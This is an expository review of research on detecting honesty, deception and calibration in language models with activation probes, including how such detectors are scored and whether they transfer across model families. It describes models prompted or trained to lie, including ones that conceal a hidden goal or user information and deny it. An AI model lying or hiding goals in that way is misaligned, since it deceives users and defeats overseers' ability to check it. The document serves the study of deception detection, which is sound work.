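# Detecting Honesty and Calibration in Neural Networks across Different Architectures

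## What is being detected and what would count as a common test

Large language models are neural networks that generate text, and some of what they write is false. A false answer can be a mistake, or it can contradict what the same model says when it isn't pushed to answer differently. Readers often can't tell which from the text alone, so since the early 2020s researchers have also recorded the numbers a model computes while it answers. They train a small classifier on those numbers to identify answers that are false, insincere or unsure.

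Researchers usually build such a classifier for one model. Developers keep releasing new models with different architectures and training data, so a detector that carries over to them is much more useful than one that must be rebuilt and rechecked each time. Whether a single test can detect dishonesty or misplaced confidence in networks that were built and trained differently depends on what the test should detect and how much must stay the same for it to count as the same test.

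### Truthfulness, honesty, deception and calibration

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". The correct answer is Canberra, but the model could have given the wrong one for several reasons. If it learned the wrong city in training and answers "Sydney" in every setting, it is making an honest error. If it answers "Canberra" to every plain question and "Sydney" only when its instructions tell it to mislead the user, it is lying. If it has no settled answer, says "Sydney" on some tries and "Canberra" or "Melbourne" on others, and adds "I am 95% sure" each time, it is making an overconfident guess. This last case may well be the most common. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when a widely used model misses an ordinary trivia question, it is more likely to have made something up than to have learned a false belief.

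Truthfulness compares a statement with the world. Honesty compares it with what the speaker believes. *Truthful AI* (2021) writes both as conditions on every statement $S$, and adds a term for having correct beliefs:

$$\text{Truthful: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$
$$\text{Honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$
$$\text{Undeluded: } \text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

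A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but a system can be honest or truthful without being both. For example, a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia may answer "Canberra" when instructed to lie, which is true but dishonest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a human example from a story by Sartre, in which a prisoner sends his guards to a cemetery where he is sure his comrade is not hiding, and the comrade turns out to be there. Traditionally, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that the listener will believe it. By that definition the prisoner lied, although he did not deceive the guards about where his comrade was. Usage varies, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) treats lies as a subset of untruths. The distinction matters for detection because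 a detector of false statements should pass the dishonest "Canberra", while a detector of dishonesty should flag it.

Ordinary truthfulness benchmarks cannot separate the two properties, because a model can fail one either by lacking the knowledge or by having it and saying something else (*Representation Engineering*, 2023). *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these cases by asking each question in two settings. One is a scenario that rewards a false answer. In the other, the question is asked neutrally three times, with two further indirect questions when the answer is yes or no, and a consistent reply is taken as the model's belief. A statement under pressure that differs from this belief counts as a lie. If the neutral replies conflict, the model is marked as having "no belief", so the overconfident guess about Sydney would not count as a lie. Across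 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, but the result is enough to show that a truthfulness score cannot stand in for an honesty score.

All of this depends on what a model "believes", and whether a neutral answer reveals a belief is disputed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty operationally undefined wherever researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) narrows the target to a "knowing falsehood", a statement the model believes to be false, and does not require intent. It accepts three kinds of evidence for the belief. The conversation may contain the fact, as when a search result naming Canberra as Australia's capital appears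 a few lines above the answer "Sydney". The model may change its answer once someone removes the pressure to lie. Or it may have trained successfully on material that it could not have predicted well without learning the fact.

When a conversation settles whether a statement is honest, anyone can label the statement from the transcript. Otherwise the label depends on the model. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues describe two specially trained models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, in matching transcripts. Only one of them has the goal, so only its denial is a lie.

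In the strict sense, deception means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, and a true statement can do this. If a model replies "Sydney is a capital city", the statement is true because Sydney is the capital of New South Wales, but the user may come away believing that it is the capital of Australia. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag the reply. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines the strict sense formally: agent $S$ deceives agent $T$ about a proposition if $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision, $T$ has a false belief about the proposition, and $S$ does not believe it. *AI Deception* (2023) doesn't require intention, only that a system systematically cause false beliefs in a way that promotes some outcome other than the truth, which one answer could hardly establish. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*,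 Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on "strategic" deception, the systematic attempt to plant a false belief in order to achieve something. Many detection studies use the word far more loosely, for false statements that a model makes because its prompt told it to.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with forecasting, where events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. A single answer cannot show whether a model is calibrated. A model that wrongly answers "Sydney" with 95% confidence may still be perfectly calibrated, because such a model gets one in twenty of its 95% answers wrong.

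| Property | Depends on the facts? | Depends on the model's belief? | Needs many answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Yes | No | No |
| Honesty | No | Yes | No |
| Deception (strict sense) | Yes, the belief it causes must be false | Yes | No |
| Calibration | Yes | Only through the confidence attached to each answer | Yes |

Papers do not always keep these rows separate. According to *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024), some researchers use "honesty" to cover truthfulness, calibration and self-knowledge, so a reported gain in honesty may be a gain in any of them.

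Researchers can get a model to lie by prompting it or by training it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, used both methods. For prompted lying, the study took trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt and asked them again under instructions that request or press for a false answer, with 64 such prompts and 64 honest ones for contrast. Trained lying needs no instruction at the time of the answer, because fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) has already taught the behaviour. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such "model organisms", which are models given a known hidden behaviour so that researchers can test detectors on them. One of them treats every user as a woman and picks feminine endings when it translates into French, yet denies having any information about the user's gender. Prompted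 lies are easy to produce, and most of the evidence comes from them. Trained lies are closer to the case people worry about, in which a model conceals something without being told to, though training a model to give a false answer such as "Sydney" may instead leave it with a new belief or a reflex.

### Activations, layers and the linear probe

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the arrangement as a "residual stream": each token position carries a running vector, and every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. In symbols, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

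$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $f_\ell$ stands for whatever the layer computes. (The formula leaves out that part of each layer, called attention, also fetches information from other positions. The rest works on each position separately.) After the last layer the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The running vector has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

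Activations are these vectors and the other intermediate numbers. A model with 60 layers produces 600 residual-stream vectors over a ten-token answer, so anyone who builds a detector has to choose which activations to read. For the Australian question, the detector could use the layer 20 vector at the token "Sydney", or the average over the whole reply.

A probe is a small classifier that takes such a vector $h$ and predicts some property. The commonest kind is linear:

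$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each entry of $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the results and $b$, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. For example, if $h = (2, 1)$, $w = (1.5, -0.5)$ and $b = -0.5$, the sum is 2 and $p$ is about 0.88. One can also think of $w$ as an arrow in the space of activations, with the score measuring how far along the arrow a vector lies, which is why researchers speak of a "truth direction" or a "deception direction".

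To train a probe, researchers run the model over labelled examples, save the chosen activations, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for one label and low for the other. The model's own weights do not change. In a typical example, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) takes activations from layer 20, averages them over all but the last five tokens of the reply, rescales every entry to mean zero and unit variance, then fits a logistic regression (the formula above) with a penalty on large weights. A simpler method skips the fitting and sets $w$ to the average activation vector for deceptive examples minus the average for truthful ones.

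Nothing in the formula is specific to honesty, so the training labels determine what the probe detects. A probe trained on true and false sentences learns something about truth, while one trained on sincere and insincere replies learns something about honesty. If the labels mark a model's answers as right or wrong, $p$ becomes an estimate of confidence. The probe will also pick up anything else that differs between the two sets of examples, so some studies add a baseline classifier without access to the activations. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), which fits new probes for each size of Google's Gemma 3, compares every probe with a classifier that uses only the frequencies of words in the text. If the wording is enough to identify a lie, a probe that detects it shows little about the inside of the model.

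### Scoring a detector

A probe is tested on examples it did not see in training. Its score depends heavily on how much these differ from the training examples, so the scores need careful interpretation.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in seven of the nine pairings, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score honest answers higher than lies.

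A detector needs a threshold as well as a ranking to decide which answers to flag as lies. Balanced accuracy measures how well it does at a fixed threshold, as the mean of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. With the six scores above and a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two of three lies and passes two of three honest answers, so balanced accuracy is 0.67. Halving all six scores leaves their order and the AUROC of 0.78 unchanged, but no score then reaches 0.5, so the detector misses every lie and balanced accuracy drops to 0.5, the same as guessing. This happens in practice. On the trained liars of Cooney and colleagues, a probe built to the design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (the "Apollo probe") had a median AUROC of 0.75 and a median balanced accuracy of 0.52. Its scores still partly separated lies from honest answers, but the threshold, which Cooney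 and colleagues had set on ordinary harmless replies, was in the wrong place.

For monitoring a model in use, the most important measure is the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of lies caught, and the false positive rate is the share of honest answers wrongly flagged. One sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of honest answers score above it, then counts the lies that also do. The limit has to be that strict because lies are rare. Among 10,000 answers with ten lies, even a 1% false positive rate produces about 100 false alarms, compared with at most ten correct ones. The figure is also easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of lies at 1% false positives, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold and got 73.2% after correcting it.

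An AUROC means little unless we know how closely the test examples resembled the training examples. When *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* split each of ten datasets 80/20 and trained and tested probes on the same dataset, they reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four sets of lies, using one 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Linear probes trained on other data averaged 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on half of each set and tested on the other half averaged 0.93, though they also had the advantage of reading the model's activations at a follow-up question about whether it had just been deceptive.

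### Measuring calibration

Calibration needs a measure of its own. The confidence may be a figure that the model states ("90%"), the probability it assigned to its own words, or the output of a probe. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

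$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of its answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 35 of them right, so accuracy in that bin is 0.7 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 30 right, so that bin has no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin's gap by its share of the answers, which gives 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

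Geng and colleagues warn that ECE depends on the width of the bins. Suppose the model in the example instead gets 40 of 50 answers right at 0.9 confidence and 35 of 50 right at 0.6. It is overconfident by 0.10 in one bin and underconfident by 0.10 in the other, so ECE is 0.10. If all the answers go into a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, and ECE is 0.

A low ECE also does not mean that a model's confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 65% of the time and assigns 65% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score. Studies of confidence therefore have to report both ECE and AUROC.

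### Architectures and model families

A neural network's architecture defines what its layers do and how information moves between them. A model family is one developer's line of models, such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen or Gemma. Two families can share an architecture but differ in training data, size and fine-tuning. One family can also contain several architectures.

Four departures from the standard transformer matter here.

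- A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative blocks inside a layer and sends each token through only a few of them.
- A state-space model replaces attention over all the earlier text with a summary of fixed size, which it updates token by token.
- A looped model runs the same layers several times over, so "layer 20" no longer picks out a single moment in the computation.
- A diffusion language model starts from masked or noisy text and refines many positions at once over a series of steps, instead of writing from left to right.

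Most studies that report results "across architectures" compare families of transformers. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) covers an unusually wide range of sizes, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, but its Llama, Mistral and Qwen models are all transformers. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) studies three transformer families, with no model above 7 billion parameters, and lists mixture-of-experts and state-space models among the cases still to test. Mixture-of-experts models have begun to appear in the newest work. Hollinsworth and colleagues probe Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, where "A17B" means that about 17 billion of the 397 billion parameters are active for any one token. This design differs only mildly from a standard transformer because it keeps the residual stream. Success on Llama, Mistral and Qwen is therefore evidence that a method works across differences in training and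 scale, but only weak evidence that it would work on looped or diffusion models.

### Three meanings of a common test

The phrase "works on many models" can describe three different achievements.

To refit a probe, researchers train a new one for each model, using the same method and new labelled data from that model. Cooney and colleagues tested their detectors this way on 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When refitting succeeds, it shows that every model in the set carries information about the property in a form that a simple classifier can read. It does not show that the models carry it in the same form, since each probe has its own $w$. Refitting also requires somebody to supply labelled lies for every new model, and nobody has these for a model that might be lying on its own account. Hollinsworth and colleagues reduce this work by drawing their training examples from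 a set of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood. The conversation itself or a well-known fact determines each label, so the labels hold whichever model processes the transcripts. Most of the transcripts contain the words of other models or of a script, so researchers still need to test whether probes trained on them detect the lies a model tells unprompted.

Researchers train a transferred probe on one model's activations and apply it to another's without new labels. The probe's weights have to carry over, usually through a translation between the two sets of activations, since the numbers in one model's vectors have no fixed correspondence to those in another's. This is the most demanding of the three, and the most informative if it succeeds, because it would show that the models represent truth or honesty in matching ways and that labelled lies from old models could help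 guard a new one. If the translation itself relies on labelled lies from the new model, however, the result is closer to a refitted probe.

A reader model processes text that another model wrote, and researchers use the reader's verdict or activations to judge that text. Because this method doesn't need the writer's internals, it works with any architecture, including models that outsiders cannot open. But a reader can detect falsehoods without detecting dishonesty. If it has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it will flag "Sydney" equally whether the writer erred, lied or guessed. A reader that sees only the text must also give the same score to the two identical denials of a hidden goal.

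Detectors that read a model's text do better when the text includes more than the answer. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on models they had trained to lie. The best was a separate model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read each transcript along with the reasoning written before the reply and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only transcripts whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave a detector that read the reasoning an advantage. A separate model can also be used to estimate confidence. Geng and colleagues describe work in which an open model answers the same question as a closed one, and the open model's token probabilities serve as an estimate of the closed model's confidence. This assumes that the same questions are hard for both models.

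Researchers who accept all these definitions still disagree about what to expect. Some think that models trained on overlapping text about the same world come to share an internal signal of truth, so a good probe, or at least a good method for making one, should carry over from model to model. Others think that probes learn cues specific to a dataset or a kind of lie. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) supports this second view with its finding that probes for different tasks mostly point in nearly unrelated directions within a single model. A third view, close to that of Smith and colleagues, is that internal states alone cannot establish honesty in any architecture, because researchers must know what the model believes before they can treat any pattern of activations as a sign of lying.

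## The view that models share an internal signal of truth

Language models learn by predicting text, and much of that text describes the same world. A model that represents whether a statement is true can better predict what comes after it. People who hold this view therefore expect any capable model to have a signal of truth in its activations, and models trained on similar text to have similar signals.

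The view bundles together three claims, and evidence for one often passes for evidence for all of them.

- The existence claim is that each model has a truth direction. It predicts that a probe fitted to labelled statements will sort new statements of the same kind in the same model.
- The generality claim is that one direction serves every topic and task within a model. It predicts that a probe fitted to statements about cities will also sort statements about chemistry, or pick out errors in summaries, without new labels.
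- The correspondence claim is that the directions in different models match. It predicts that once researchers have lined up two models' activations using ordinary unlabelled text, the direction from one model will sort statements in the other.

A model could have a separate truth direction for each topic, in which case only the claim that truth directions exist would be true. Two models could also each have a general truth direction without any simple match between the two directions.

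### Truth directions found model by model

The claim that this signal exists rests on experiments with very simple sentences. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 on statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." Even in statements this simple, truth correlates with other properties. "Paris" and "France" often appear together, so a probe trained on simple city statements might only learn to detect familiar pairings. Marks and Tegmark therefore added a version of each statement with "not" in it, and included both claims that one number is larger than another and claims that it is smaller. "The city of Paris is not in France" contains a familiar pairing but is false, so a probe that separates true from false statements in both versions must detect something other than familiar pairings.

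To choose which activations to probe, they copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far the model's output shifted towards "TRUE". In the 13-billion-parameter model, one influential group of activations was at the end of the statement, including the full stop, and they took their probes' inputs from this group.

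They computed the direction in several ways. The simplest is the difference between the class means, $\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$, where the positive class is the true statements. They compared it with the direction from logistic regression. The two can differ when another feature, such as the topic, partly overlaps with truth. Logistic regression then tilts its direction away from that feature, which helps it classify the training examples but can move it away from the direction the model uses.

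Marks and Tegmark added the direction $\theta$ to the model's activations at the end of false statements about what Spanish words mean, then checked whether the model labelled those statements true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels real truths. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the class-means direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85. Subtracting it from true statements to make the model label them false scored 0.97 on the corresponding scale. The logistic regression direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although logistic regression probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A direction learned from statements about cities therefore changed how the model labelled statements about vocabulary, which is much better evidence for an internal signal of truth than classification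 alone.

A control result complicates this, because a direction computed from likely and unlikely text with no truth value still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model, even though it classified truth poorly. Among the Spanish statements, the true ones are nearly always more probable, so some of the effect may come from plausibility. Marks and Tegmark did not explain the control result.

They also studied only LLaMA-2. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, extended the search to six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, all of them transformers. They used statements on six topics with their negations, and approximated each activation vector as

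$$\hat{a} = \mu_{\text{topic}} + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\tau$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, while $p$ is $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The second direction, $t_P$, reverses for negated statements. Both directions are found by least squares, which minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{a}$ and the real activations.

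The formula accounts for an earlier embarrassment, that truth probes trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones. For affirmative sentences, the step from false to true is $2(t_G + t_P)$, so a probe trained on them points roughly along $t_G + t_P$. For negated sentences the step is $2(t_G - t_P)$. The probe's score then changes in proportion to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

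which is close to zero if the two arrows are about equally long. The probe fails even though a direction that works for both kinds of sentence is there to be found.

Bürger and colleagues then built a detector that applies logistic regression to two numbers per statement: its position along $t_G$ and its position along a direction that marks negation. In LLaMA3-8B it classified 94% of statements on unseen topics correctly. It did as well on 104 role-play replies, some of them lies, such as an estate agent's denial that a house has termites. Ordinary logistic regression classified 79% of these replies correctly. The prompts stated the relevant facts, though, so the lies contradicted text the model had just processed. The model also gave only six honest replies when it had an incentive to lie, so the test could barely show whether the detector was responding to lies or to the incentive.

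The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in all six models, but true and false statements separated best at layer 12 in LLaMA3-8B, layer 13 in Mistral-7B and layer 16 in Gemma-7B. Bürger and colleagues refitted the probes for each model, so "universal" in the title means that the pattern recurs. This recurrence supports the existence claim across model families but not the correspondence claim. They did no interventions.

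In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) later proposed a reason for the pattern to recur. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. Information about whether the last statement was true therefore helps predict the next one. The model first memorized individual facts. After much more training, it began to separate true from false along a line, and its predictions improved. They report a similar pattern in pretrained language models. If ordinary text clusters in this way, learning to predict it well would favor developing a truth direction in any model, though the argument does not imply that the direction would be the same each time.

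### One direction for many tasks

Marks and Tegmark found that in the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements as true or false. How well the signal generalized also seemed to depend on model size. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, while in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated along a common direction.

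These are still short factual sentences. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, used a much wider range of 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. The hyperplane is the flat boundary, at right angles to the truth direction, that separates answers scored as true from those scored as false. They first trained a logistic regression probe only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It reached 82% accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions but only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

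They then trained probes on up to 14 tasks, comprising 41 datasets, and tested them on three tasks not used in training: closed-book questions, summaries and sentence completions. Accuracy generally rose as they added training tasks. Cutting the examples from 800 per dataset to ten made little difference, so the variety of the data mattered much more than the amount. With all 14 training tasks, the class-means probe averaged 70% on the three test tasks in LLaMA2-7B, 74% in LLaMA2-13B and 77% in Mistral-7B.

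Liu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the three models, so this universality is across datasets within one model. They came closest to testing transfer between models when they applied the LLaMA2-7B probes to a fine-tuned copy of the same model, where accuracy rose to about 75%. The copy started from the same weights, so this result is little evidence about models trained independently.

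I would call 70% good evidence of some shared signal and poor evidence of a usable detector.

Asking LLaMA2-13B whether an answer was correct worked almost as well as the probe (73% against 74%), but in Mistral-7B the probe beat the best such baseline by 13 points. The labels mark whether answers are right or wrong, and other models wrote many of those answers, so the direction concerns truthfulness, and these results don't show whether it also tracks honesty. Later work has given less support to the claim that the direction is general. For example, a 2025 study found that probes for different tasks point in nearly unrelated directions.

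### Why different models might agree

The main argument that models share an internal signal of truth comes from research that isn't about lying. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks with different designs, objectives and training data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where the shadows on the wall represent the training data.

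To compute their measure, researchers feed the same items to two models, list each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in each model's activations, and average the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. If $k$ is ten and a sentence's two lists share four neighbours, that sentence contributes 0.4 to the average. The measure never compares one model's vectors directly with the other's, so it works even if the two models' vectors have different lengths or unrelated entries.

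Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks resembled each other more. They also compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions, and found that better language models agreed more with the vision models. The agreement score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

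They expect convergence because few representations can serve many tasks at once, so training on more data and more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger models are more likely to find the best of these, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also work through an idealized world in which every event has exactly one image and one description. A model that learns which observations occur close together ends up with vectors that satisfy

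$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + c$$

where $P(a \mid b)$ is the chance of observing $a$ near $b$, $P(a)$ is the chance of observing $a$ at all, and $c$ is a constant. The fraction depends on the events and is the same for images and descriptions, so models of either kind arrive at the same table of inner products, apart from the constant.

That would be enough for correspondence. Two sets of vectors with identical inner products differ only by a rotation or reflection $R$. If $h_B = R\,h_A$ for every input, then

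$$w \cdot h_A = (Rw)\cdot h_B$$

so applying $R$ to a probe's weights makes it give exactly the same scores in the second model. Researchers could estimate $R$ from unlabelled sentences. Real models are not this tidy, and *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis more loosely, as convergence on the same representation "up to some transform". The more complicated the transform, the less use the hypothesis is for moving a linear probe.

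Huh and colleagues infer that models should make fewer false statements as they grow, provided the training data is varied and informative enough. Even if they are right, larger models need not be more honest, as the MASK results showed.

### What later tests did to the hypothesis

Part of the 2024 evidence has not held up. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Longer vectors produce more chance similarity, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which image and counting only similarity above the shuffled level.

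The correction lowered the correlation between the language models' ability and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole table of inner products, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Better models are more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. Gröger and colleagues say this "refines rather than refutes" the hypothesis, and call the weaker version Aristotelian.

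The weaker version gives much less support for shared truth directions, because the rotation argument needs matching inner products. Shared neighbours don't guarantee that a straight line from false to true in one model is also straight in another, so researchers would have to test this. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that studies reach conflicting conclusions on convergence partly because their measures test different criteria. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise notes that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. A high score on one measure therefore doesn't show that two models match in the specific way a probe needs.

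*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) challenges the neighbour result. An image and its caption shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 items, but only 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have few other cars near it, so both models have the same ones as nearest neighbours. In a large collection, the nearest neighbours in the vision model are cars in the same pose, while those in the language model are captions about the same make. This is a serious problem for claims about images and text, but agreement between models of the same kind stayed stable as the collection grew. The hypothesis is therefore better supported for lie detection, which usually compares two language models.

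Even there, models may not be similar in the part of the computation that matters. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. They split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be right. Average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the reverse. If similarity came from representing the world correctly, we would expect it to be highest on the problems the models solve.

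Usama and Chang also found that models with random weights resembled each other more than trained models did (0.864 versus 0.612). They conclude that much of the similarity comes from architecture, which is another reason not to extrapolate from transformers to other designs. Their high scores are probably inflated, because they used only 800 problems with vectors of well over a thousand entries and did not apply Gröger and colleagues' correction. Inflation explains the fall to 0.274 less convincingly, since a model's vectors are the same length before and after the split. When they moved a correctness probe between models, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

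Other critics accept that models are alike but dispute what the similarity means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends alignment between models but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures are not enough to show that models represent the same reality. This matters for truth probes because models trained on the same web pages can absorb the same misconceptions, so a direction they all share might mark what people commonly write rather than what is true. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with the simple, uncontroversial statements they used.

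## The view that probes learn cues specific to a dataset or a kind of lie

A probe uses any feature that separates its training examples, and honesty is rarely the only one. Suppose a probe reads two numbers from a model's activations. The first is +1 for an honest answer and −1 for a lie. The second is unrelated to honesty, but in the training data it is +3 for honest answers and −3 for lies, perhaps because the two groups followed different system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). The probe's weights are the difference between the class means, (2, 6), so it weights the unrelated cue three times as heavily as the honesty signal. It sorts new examples from the same dataset perfectly. If the cue is reversed in a second dataset, an honest answer there scores 2 × 1 + 6 × (−3) = −16 and a lie scores +16. AUROC falls to 0, even though the first number still separates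 honest answers from lies.

On this view, most of the high scores in the literature come from cues specific to a dataset or a kind of lie. Models may still have a signal of truth, but these cues are easier for a probe to find in the usual training data. Any capable model represents whether it was prompted to be honest or deceptive, so a probe that detects the prompt will succeed when refitted on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. Its results would then look like those of a lie detector that works across model families.

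### A separate direction for each task

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, a group at Apple, fitted one probe for each of seven question-answering datasets in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They labelled each of a model's answers as right or wrong, so these probes estimate correctness and bear on lying only indirectly. The main results come from Qwen 2.5 7B, with similar ones from Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. To compare two probes, they computed the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors:

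$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{|w_1|\,|w_2|}$$

The cosine between two probes' directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two datasets about general knowledge, had a cosine above 0.7, and each worked well on the other's questions. The probes for biology questions and mathematics problems differed from the rest. Across all pairs, more similar probes tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59).

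"Orthogonal" overstates how different the directions are. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of Qwen's vectors, typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.4 would be considerable overlap. Logistic regression also tilts its direction away from interfering features, as Marks and Tegmark pointed out, and those features differ between biology and arithmetic. Two probes could therefore use the same signal but have a fairly low cosine.

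The experiments on mixed training are stronger evidence for this view. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on a seventh. Whichever dataset they held out, the probe did substantially worse than one trained on that dataset. They then used labels from the held-out dataset to find the best weighted sum of the other six datasets' probes, and this also did worse. So at least part of each task's direction cannot be obtained from the other tasks.

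A probe trained on all seven datasets did nearly as well as the seven dedicated probes. But so did simply adding the seven sets of weights together. To see why, suppose that $w_1$ and $w_2$ are at right angles, and that right and wrong answers in the first task differ along $w_1$. Then

$$(w_1 + w_2)\cdot w_1 = |w_1|^2$$

which is positive, so the sum still sorts the first task, and by the same argument the second. One set of weights can serve many tasks that share nothing.

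In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which examined Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. They also failed on lies told in a setting that inverts the usual expectations, and a probe trained on those lies scored only about 0.28 on the five ordinary types. Training on everything at once gave high scores everywhere, which the paper interprets as evidence of directions general to all these domains. A single set of weights did work across all of them, but it might be a sum of unrelated directions, so only tests on tasks absent from training can show that the tasks share a signal. Liu and colleagues ran such tests with 41 training datasets and got 70% to 77%, so the tasks probably do share a signal, but finding it takes much more varied training than six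 datasets provide.

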